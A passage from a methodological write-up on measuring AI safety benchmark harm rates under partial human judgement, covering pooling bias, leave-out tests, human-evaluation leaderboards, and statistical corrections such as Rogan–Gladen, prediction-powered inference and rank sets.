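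The swaps were mostly between similar systems. Under the full judgements, 509 of the 1,653 pairs of unpooled runs differed statistically significantly in mean average precision. With 100 judgements per query, depth-k pooling found 460 of these differences. The other 49 pairs stayed in the right order, but their differences were no longer significant. None of the eight methods reversed a significant difference, and Otero and colleagues concluded that the methods weren't strongly biased against unpooled runs.

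However, TREC had pooled some runs from each team, as Voorhees and colleagues explain, so the unpooled runs had related runs from the same teams in the pool. The test therefore resembles leaving out single runs more than leaving out whole teams. Otero and colleagues also assumed that the full TREC-8 judgements were fair to unpooled runs, so their test measures only the extra error from judging fewer documents.

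### Rebuilding a safety benchmark without one family

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) ran the closest published test on a safety benchmark in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and rewrote them using existing jailbreak methods. Four small models (two Llama, one Gemma and one OLMo) helped produce and select the prompts. The final benchmark had 500 prompts, chosen to work against as many of the four models as possible.

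Selecting prompts partly for their success against Llama and Gemma models could make those families look less safe than others. To check, the researchers rebuilt the benchmark without the two Llama models, then again without the Gemma model, and retested other models from the same families.

| Family left out | Model tested | Harm rate, original → rebuilt | Rank, original → rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
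| Llama | Llama-3.1-70B | 93.8% → 93.6% | 6 → 6 |
| Llama | Llama-3-8B-RR | 7.0% → 5.6% | 1 → 1 |
| Gemma | Gemma-2-27B | 90.2% → 88.6% | 5 → 4 |
| Gemma | Gemma-3-12B | 97.4% → 96.8% | 8 → 8 |

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of significant bias. All four harm rates fell by small amounts, as they would if the original prompts were slightly biased against these families. With 500 prompts, a 90% harm rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the test couldn't reliably detect a bias of a point or two.

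They also compared the rankings of ten models. Leaving out Llama gave a τ of 0.87 with the original ranking, or three swaps among 45 pairs, and leaving out Gemma or OLMo gave 0.91, or two swaps. For comparison, they kept all four models but built a new benchmark without any of the original prompts, which caused four swaps. Leaving out a family therefore changed the ranking no more than replacing the prompts did.

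The study tests how the prompts were chosen, not how the responses were judged. An automatic judge labelled every model's responses in both the original and rebuilt benchmarks, so no model lost any judgements. If the judge had missed harmful responses from Gemma models, it would probably have missed them in both versions, and the comparison would have shown little change. To test the judging as well, evaluators would need human labels for each family and a judge developed without that family's labels.

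### Newcomers unlike any pooled model

A leave-out test can only use models that already exist, and models released at about the same time may be similar. A later generation could differ from all of them more than they differ from one another. For example, if every pooled model refuses with a short apology, the test can't show how a judge handles a new model that discusses a dangerous request at length before declining it.

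Voorhees and colleagues recognise this limit in search. Tests based on the runs available when a collection was built can find real problems, but they can also miss "unknown unknowns", so a poor result is stronger evidence than a good one. TREC-8 passed its early leave-out tests, but only new judgements made more than 20 years later showed that it was also fair to three neural systems. The shallow pools that Yilmaz and colleagues simulated were not fair to them.

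Evaluators can make the test harder by leaving out every model released after a certain date. They could develop a judge on the older models, score the newer ones, and repeat with later dates. If the errors grow with the gap in time, the judge probably needs new labels for each generation. Splitting by date is closer to how a benchmark is used than leaving out model families at random, though the next generation could still produce a kind of response that no earlier one did.

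In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang and colleagues ran their benchmark on 13 models that they hadn't used to build it, including newer ones and ones trained to reason before answering. Ten of the 13 had higher harm rates than the average of the four small models. The prompts still worked on these models, but a high success rate doesn't show that the benchmark ranked them correctly.

### Judging every entrant

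The most direct remedy is to judge every new model's responses when it enters the ranking. In search, this becomes cheaper as the pool grows. Nelson and colleagues began with five configurations of a system for searching financial news and reached 62 in four weeks. Judging each configuration separately would have taken about 3.77 million judgements, but they needed 766,350 because many configurations returned the same documents. GPT-4.1 cost them about $800, or a tenth of a cent per judgement.

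A safety benchmark would save few judgements this way, since each model writes its own responses. Adding a model to a benchmark of 1,000 prompts takes about 1,000 new judgements, however many models have already been judged. But adding a model doesn't change the existing scores, because a harm rate depends only on the model's own responses. By contrast, the averages of some search measures, including nDCG, can shift slightly as the pool grows.

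Khashabi, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *GENIE: Toward Reproducible and Standardized Human Evaluation for Text Generation*, describe a system in which people judged every submitted model. Developers could submit a model's outputs at any time for translation, summarisation, question answering or commonsense reasoning. GENIE automatically sent a sample to paid online workers and added the model's score to a public ranking. By the time of the paper, it had ranked about 50 submissions from ten research groups.

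To control the cost, GENIE used the same random subset of each test for every model. Each output had one rater. Rating 800 short outputs cost about $600 per submission, and rating 300 longer ones cost about $350. At these prices, 50 submissions would cost between $17,500 and $30,000.

At GENIE's price for shorter tasks, 75 cents a judgement, rating each *Do-Not-Answer* response once would cost about $700 per model, and rating each three times would cost about $2,100. Three ratings for each of AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would cost $27,000. Safety judgements might cost more, because responses can be long and reading harmful material is unpleasant.

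With a subset of 800 prompts and a true harm rate of 3%, the standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points, which is small enough for some comparisons. The subset would be too small to confirm AILuminate's top grade, which permits a harm rate of up to 0.1%, because a model with a rate of 0.3% would still have a 9% chance of giving no harmful responses.

In GENIE's translation results, people rated two sets of translations very differently even though the automatic measure ROUGE scored them the same. Professional human translations and those from the smallest of the researchers' own models both got 59.3 from ROUGE, but people gave them 75.2 and 50.7 respectively. The human scores for the two best systems were closer, at 75.7 and 75.2, with margins of error of about 2 points, so neither system was clearly better than the other or than the human translations.

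Judging models as they arrive creates another problem, because the people who judge a new model may be stricter or less careful than those who judged earlier ones. Khashabi and colleagues had workers rate the same 360 answers on three days and found the results broadly stable. This suggests that ratings are comparable over short gaps, but a safety benchmark may need them to be comparable over years.

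GENIE also replaced a tenth of the outputs with test questions, half with a correct answer and half with an answer taken from a different question. On a translation task, the test questions identified five careless workers out of 88. In earlier trials, a few such workers had completed up to half of the work, so they can do a lot of damage.

A safety benchmark could use old responses in the same way by mixing some that already have human labels with each new model's responses, without telling the raters which are which. If the new raters marked 8% of these old responses as harmful and the original raters had marked 5%, stricter judging could explain at least part of a new model's higher harm rate.

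## Estimating and correcting the error from partial judgement

Evaluators can estimate a new model's harm rate by having people judge a random sample of responses, provided the evaluators know each response's chance of being selected. If an automatic judge has labelled all the responses, they can also use the sample to estimate the judge's errors and subtract them. Neither approach is reliable if the sample contains only pooled models' responses.

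### Weighting by the chance of selection

Let yᵢ be 1 if a model's response i is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let n be the number of responses. Evaluators send response i to a human judge with a probability πᵢ that they set in advance. The probability can differ between responses but is never zero. The estimated harm rate is

(1/n) × the sum, over the judged responses, of yᵢ / πᵢ.

A harmful response with a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore counts ten times if people judge it.

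The estimate is unbiased because each response contributes the right amount on average. Over many repeated draws, response i adds yᵢ/πᵢ in a share πᵢ of them and nothing in the rest, so its average contribution is

πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ + (1 − πᵢ) × 0 = yᵢ.

Adding up these averages and dividing by n gives the true harm rate. This argument requires random selection, but it doesn't require the read and unread responses to be alike. Worst-case bounds require neither, because they assume nothing about the unread responses.

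In a made-up example, an automatic filter flags 100 of a model's 1,000 responses. People read all the flagged responses and a random tenth of the others.

| Group | Responses | Judged | Found harmful | Weight, 1/π | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 90 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 62 | | 80 |

The estimate is 8%. Dropping the unjudged responses would give 33%, and counting them as safe would give 6.2%. If 20 of the unflagged responses are harmful, the standard error from choosing which responses to judge is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for a simple random sample of 190. The filter makes the labelling more efficient even though it misses a quarter of the harmful responses.

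The estimate becomes erratic when some responses have a very small chance of being read. If people read only nine of the 900 unflagged responses, each harmful one they find counts as 100. In about 82% of draws they would find none and estimate a harm rate of 6%. In the rest they would estimate at least 16%. The average over all draws is still 8%.

### Why weighting can't repair a newcomer's score

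If a response has no chance of selection, its weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The evaluators have to leave it out, so it contributes 0 to the estimate whether or not it is harmful. When this applies to all of a newcomer's responses, the recorded judgements would be the same whether the newcomer were perfectly safe or always harmful, so no formula can tell the two cases apart. Giving more weight to pooled models' responses doesn't help, because the weights correct only for unequal chances among responses that could have been selected.

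Schnabel, Frazier and colleagues (2016), in *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions*, give the equivalent condition for search, which is that every document that would add to a system's score must have some chance of being selected for judgement. They suggest adding a small constant to every document's chance, which makes the judgements more reusable for new systems but the estimates for current ones less precise.

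A safety benchmark can't give a chance of selection to responses that don't exist yet, so it needs a fresh sample from each newcomer.

### How well weighted samples work in search

Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on 20 systems from TREC-8 whose top 100 results had all been judged, so they knew the true scores. They scored each system by discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the relevance of its results and gives less weight to those further down. With a budget of five judgements per query, they compared a weighted sample with two forms of pooling. The table gives the average and standard deviation over 100 repetitions for three of the systems.

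| System | True score | Judging the top five results for every query | Judging all results for a few random queries | Weighted sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mds08a3 | 6.96 | 1.93 | 7.32 ± 5.05 | 6.86 ± 0.76 |
| nttd8ale | 9.01 | 2.41 | 8.79 ± 5.30 | 8.97 ± 0.87 |
| weaver2 | 7.48 | 1.94 | 8.40 ± 6.59 | 7.53 ± 0.83 |

Judging only the top five results gave each system little more than a quarter of its true score. Judging a few queries in full gave unbiased estimates, but they varied far more than the systems' scores differed. The weighted sample's estimates were unbiased and much more precise, though their standard deviation of 0.8 is still too large to separate mds08a3 from weaver2 reliably.

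Shallow pooling also changed the order of five artificial systems. One ranked items perfectly except that it put its seven worst items first. Its true score was only 5% below the best system's, but it scored zero because the evaluators looked only at the first five places. Two other systems swapped places. By contrast, the weighted sample's 95% confidence intervals contained the true score in 92% to 96% of repetitions.

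Evaluators who only want to know which of two systems is better need even fewer judgements. A document in the same position in both rankings has no effect on the difference between the systems' scores, so Schnabel and colleagues sampled mostly where the rankings differed. On the TREC-8 data, this cut the variance of the estimated difference by 78% compared with an earlier sampling method.

A safety benchmark could do something similar by oversampling prompts on which an automatic judge gives two models different verdicts. The other prompts would still need some chance of selection, because the judge may have missed a harmful response from one of the models.

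Pooling can also bias evaluation outside search, as in knowledge base population, where programs extract facts from text to fill a database. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) cites a 2017 study by Chaganty and others as evidence of this bias, which means that a real improvement in a program may not raise its score.

### Correcting for recall and false alarms

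An automatic judge's verdicts on the unread responses can add information to a human sample. For a judge with recall r and false-alarm rate f, the measured rate m of a model with true harm rate p averages rp + f(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (m − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Evaluators estimate r and f by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. If r is 90%, f is 5% and the judge flags 10.1% of a model's responses, the corrected rate is (0.101 − 0.05)/0.85, or 6%.

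The divisor, r − f, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in m or f. The corrected rate can also be negative, which can easily happen by chance with very safe models. If the judge in the example flagged only 4% of a model's responses, the corrected rate would be −1.2%, and the evaluators would have to set it to 0.

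### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and others introduced a different correction, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in 2023. It doesn't need separate estimates of r and f, because it measures the judge's average error directly:

corrected rate = m − (share of labelled responses that the judge flags − share that people call harmful).

Suppose the judge flags 10.1% of a model's unlabelled responses as harmful. In a random sample of 200 labelled responses, the judge flags 21 as harmful, while people label 13 of the 200 as harmful. The judge therefore overestimates the harmful rate in the sample by 4 percentage points, and subtracting this from 10.1% gives a corrected rate of 6.1%.

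Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two corrections. Let L be the number of responses with a human label, and n the number with only the judge's verdict. The variances are approximately

Rogan–Gladen: [m(1 − m)/n + ((1 − p)f(1 − f) + pr(1 − r))/L] / (r − f)²

PPI: m(1 − m)/n + ((1 − p)f + p(1 − r) − (m − p)²)/L.

In both formulas, the term divided by n comes from the unlabelled responses and the term divided by L from the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any judge better than chance, PPI's variance in large samples never exceeds Rogan–Gladen's, and that the two variances are equal only if the judge is perfect.

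A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge's verdicts count:

corrected rate = share of labelled responses that people call harmful + λ × (share of unlabelled responses that the judge flags − share of labelled responses that it flags).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. Evaluators choose the value that minimises the variance. The next table applies these formulas to a model with a true harm rate of 6% and 1,000 responses, of which people have labelled 200.

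| Method | Standard error with a good judge (r = 90%, f = 5%) | Standard error with a weak judge (r = 60%, f = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.2 points | 5.0 points |
| PPI | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |

Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are both less precise here than estimating from the 200 human labels alone. When few responses are harmful, even a low false-alarm rate adds a lot of noise. PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the judge less weight (λ = 0.42 for the good judge and 0.20 for the weak one).

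In simulations by Chen and colleagues, PPI++'s intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI's. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++'s. The lowest rate they simulated was 10%, higher than any of the six models' harm rates in *Do-Not-Answer*, so the simulations don't test the corrections on models that are rarely harmful.

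Chen and colleagues also used real human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' responses. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 comparisons each, kept a random 10% of the human choices and had a language model judge the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times, aiming for intervals that contained the true win rate 90% of the time.

In some cases, intervals based on the uncorrected verdicts never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it close to the target 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but at 76 to 96 points wide they were almost useless.

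Even the PPI++ intervals were too wide to show which model people preferred, since the true win rates were between 45% and 52%. The usual formula would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human choices alone, so using the judges seems to have saved no human labelling on these comparisons.

### How much labelling a weak measure saves

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang tested a closely related method several years earlier. They collected about 10,000 human judgements of machine-generated summaries and answers to questions, then combined them with automatic measures such as ROUGE. Their correction reduced the cost of human evaluation by only 7% to 13%.

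The share of human judgements saved is

ρ² / (1 + γ),

where ρ is the correlation between the automatic measure and the average human verdict on individual responses. γ is the variance between different people's verdicts on the same response, divided by the variance in average verdicts between responses. The formula assumes that evaluators can run the automatic measure on many more responses than people label.

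If raters always agree, γ is 0, and an automatic measure needs a correlation of at least 0.71 with human judgement to halve the labelling. If γ is 1, even a perfect automatic measure only halves the labelling, because evaluators still need enough human judgements to average out the raters' disagreements. Chaganty and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method using the same automatic scores has a lower worst-case variance.

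For one question-answering system, ROUGE's correlation with human verdicts was 0.31, and γ for that task was about 0.95, so the formula gives a saving of 5%. Of the 1,100 distinct answers that people had marked correct, 815 got a low ROUGE score. Yet ROUGE ranked whole systems much as people did. An automatic measure can therefore rank systems well and still save little labelling, because the saving depends on how accurately it scores individual responses.

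Current automatic judges are usually better than ROUGE, but the same arithmetic applies to them. In the earlier table, PPI++ saves about 36% of the human labels with the good judge and 10% with the weak one. Better human judgements also help. When annotators edited summaries to fix them instead of rating them on a scale, their disagreement fell to about a third, but each edit cost about $0.40, compared with $0.15 for a rating.

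### When all the labels come from pooled models

Suppose an automatic judge flags 12% of a newcomer's responses. On the pooled models, human labels show that the judge flags 3 percentage points too many, so PPI gives the newcomer a corrected rate of 9%. But if the judge flags 2 points too few of the newcomer's responses, the true rate is 14%, and the correction has increased the error from 2 points to 5.

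The error in the corrected rate is the judge's average error on the newcomer minus its average error on the pooled models, which here is −2 − 3 = −5 points. Labels from the pooled models provide no information about the judge's error on the newcomer.

The confidence interval does not reflect this error. Suppose the newcomer has 1,000 responses, people have labelled 3,000 responses from pooled models, and the judge gets 7% of those wrong. The 95% interval for the newcomer is then about 6.8% to 11.2%, which excludes the true rate. Ten times as many pooled labels would narrow the interval slightly, but it would still exclude the true rate. A pooled model with a human-judged rate of 13% on 1,000 prompts would seem significantly more harmful than the newcomer, although the pooled model is safer.

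Labelling 200 of the newcomer's own responses, chosen at random, would remove the bias. If the judge got 8% of these wrong, the 95% interval would typically run from about 9.5% to 18.5%. This is twice as wide as the interval from the pooled labels, but centred on the true rate on average.

Rogan–Gladen needs only r and f to be the same across models, so it can handle differences in harm rate better than subtracting one model's average error from another's measured rate. If r is 90% and f is 5% for every model, the measured rate is 4.1 points too high for a model with a true harm rate of 6%, but only 0.5 points too high for one with a true rate of 30%. Subtracting 4.1 points from the second model's measured rate of 30.5% would give 26.4%, while Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 30%.

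### Using one calibration for every model

This suggests a tempting shortcut, which is to estimate r and f once and apply them to every later model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines what happens when the judge's accuracy differs between models. If the recall and false-alarm rate on the newcomer are really r′ and f′, the corrected rate is wrong by

[(r′ − r)p + (f′ − f)(1 − p)] / (r − f).

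With r = 90%, f = 5% and a true harm rate of 6%, raising the newcomer's false-alarm rate from 5% to 7% adds 2.2 points to its corrected rate, while lowering its recall from 90% to 70% subtracts only 1.4 points. The hate-speech judge's errors varied enough by model to make differences of this size plausible.

A shared calibration also can't change the order of the models it corrects. With the same r and f, the difference between two corrected rates is

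(mₐ − m_b) / (r − f),

so the correction stretches the gap between the judge's raw scores without ever reversing it. If the raw scores put two newcomers in the wrong order, the corrected scores will too, usually with a larger apparent difference.

PPI++ does not avoid this problem. When it estimates one model's rate from labels on another model's responses, λ must equal 1/(r − f), and Fiedler shows that PPI++ is then identical to Rogan–Gladen. Its advantage depends on having labelled responses from each model.

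Fiedler tested the methods on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with questions from MMLU-Pro, using an answer key instead of human labels. A judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The labels came from a random third of the questions, and the rest were used for testing. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

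| Method | Models that supplied labels | Mathematics (true difference: 0.3) | Biology (true difference: 4.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | none | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen | Qwen only | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, twice the labels | both | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++ | both | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |
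| PPI++, twice the labels | both | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |

In biology, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its raw verdicts ranked Gemma below Qwen, although Gemma was better, and the shared calibration more than doubled the error. PPI++ got the order right but overestimated the difference so much that its intervals excluded the true value. Each subject's results all used a single random split of the questions, so an unlucky split may be part of the reason.

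Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear sign that a shared calibration could mislead. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared calibration made two almost equally accurate models look significantly different. Calculating these figures also requires labelled responses from every model, so a shared calibration saves much less labelling than intended.

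Fiedler's simulations support the same conclusion. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared calibration had a larger bias than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. With PPI++ and labels from both models, the intervals contained the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time.

### When earlier results decide what people judge

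Even labels from every model can mislead if evaluators collect them unevenly. Ranking websites often choose the next comparison based on earlier results, for example by showing people the leading models more often. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining a judge's predictions with inverse-probability weights. Its method, PP-Rank, gives more weight to a human verdict if the website was unlikely to choose that pair of models.

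They tested it on ten models' responses to about 64,000 prompts, using a separate AI model to simulate human preferences. Each of the 1,000 trials used 10,000 comparisons with a simulated human verdict and 30,000 prompts with only the judge's predictions. They estimated a strength score for each model from these comparisons, then calculated a 90% interval for the difference between the scores in each of the 45 pairs of models. The table shows how often the interval contained the true difference for whichever pair had the lowest rate.

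| How the platform chose most comparisons | Human verdicts, unweighted | Human verdicts, weighted | PPI++, unweighted | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among the five current leaders | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Between models with similar scores | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| By Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule, almost uniform here | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| By a variant of its 2025 rule, which favours leaders | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

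PPI++ failed when the platform chose comparisons unevenly, probably because it measured the judge's errors mostly on some pairs and applied the result to all of them. This is the same mistake as correcting a new model's score with labels from the pooled models. Using the judge's predictions alone gave a success rate of 0% under all four rules.

The intervals in Kawano and colleagues' experiment with PRISM failed for a similar reason. Weighting would correct them only if evaluators knew how the chance of labelling a response depended on users' ratings.

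PP-Rank's scores had a mean squared error 30% to 36% lower than scores from weighted human verdicts alone. These results come from simulated preferences about which response is better, so the gain could be quite different for human verdicts on harm.

Sargent and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a judge can replace people. Unless human verdicts are perfectly predictable, the platform must keep some minimum chance of choosing each pair. If a pair's chance shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of its win rate can improve at the usual pace as the total number of comparisons grows.

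However, a good judge can lower the minimum. In a separate simulation, Sargent and colleagues used this effect to run expensive models less often without losing precision. The cost fell by 53% with a judge that used the true preference probabilities, by 14% with a mediocre judge and by 0.2% with an uninformative one.

### From intervals to sets of possible ranks

A ranking normally gives each model one place, even when the data can't determine the order. Evaluators can instead report a rank set, which contains every place a model could plausibly hold. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi and others, 2024) applied prediction-powered inference to rankings of language models, using PPI++. Sargent and colleagues calculate rank sets as follows.

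1. Calculate a confidence interval for the difference between every pair of models.
2. If an interval excludes zero, treat the order of that pair as settled.
3. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that are definitely better.
4. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are definitely worse.

For example, four models have estimated harm rates of 2%, 3%, 5% and 9%, and each difference has a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points.

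| Model | Estimated harm rate | Definitely safer models | Definitely more harmful models | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | none | C, D | 1–2 |
| B | 3% | none | D | 1–3 |
| C | 5% | A | D | 2–3 |
| D | 9% | A, B, C | none | 4 |

A has the lowest estimate, but B could also be the safest. Only D has a definite rank.

The intervals must all be correct at once, because a single wrong interval can give a model the wrong rank set. Sargent and colleagues therefore widen the intervals until the chance that all of them contain the true differences reaches the intended level. If all the intervals contain the true differences, every model's rank set includes its true rank.

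Rank sets can be wide. According to Sargent and colleagues, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 had possible ranks from 1 to 29, and the sets for the top five models averaged 27 ranks. In their own test with ten models, PP-Rank reduced the average width from 2.07 to 1.87.

Human verdicts alone were enough to identify the best model with confidence in 38% of trials when the platform chose pairs at random, and in 52% when it focused on the models still in contention. Adding the judge's predictions through PP-Rank raised this to 74%.

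A rank set is built from intervals, so it is unreliable if they are. In the 12% example, the interval computed from the pooled labels would exclude the newcomer's true harm rate, so the newcomer's rank set could exclude its true rank.

The table below compares the methods. They all treat the human labels as correct, so they can't detect mistakes that the raters share.

| Method | What evaluators need | Error it estimates or corrects | Error it misses |
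|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | A known, non-zero chance of selection for every response | Distortion from judging some responses more often than others | Any harm from a model whose responses had no chance of selection |
| Rogan–Gladen with each model's own labels | Enough labelled responses from each model to estimate r and f | False alarms and missed harm on that model | Differences between the labelled and unlabelled responses |
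| Rogan–Gladen with a shared calibration | Labels from any model, and the same r and f for all | The average distortion in the judge's scores | Differences in the judge's accuracy between models |
| PPI and PPI++ | A random labelled sample from each model | The judge's average error on that model | Bias in how evaluators chose the sample |
| PP-Rank | A known, non-zero chance of selection for every pair of models | The judge's errors and uneven choice of comparisons | Changes in people's preferences over time |
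| Rank sets | Intervals for all pairs that hold at the same time | Uncertainty about each model's place | Any bias in those intervals |
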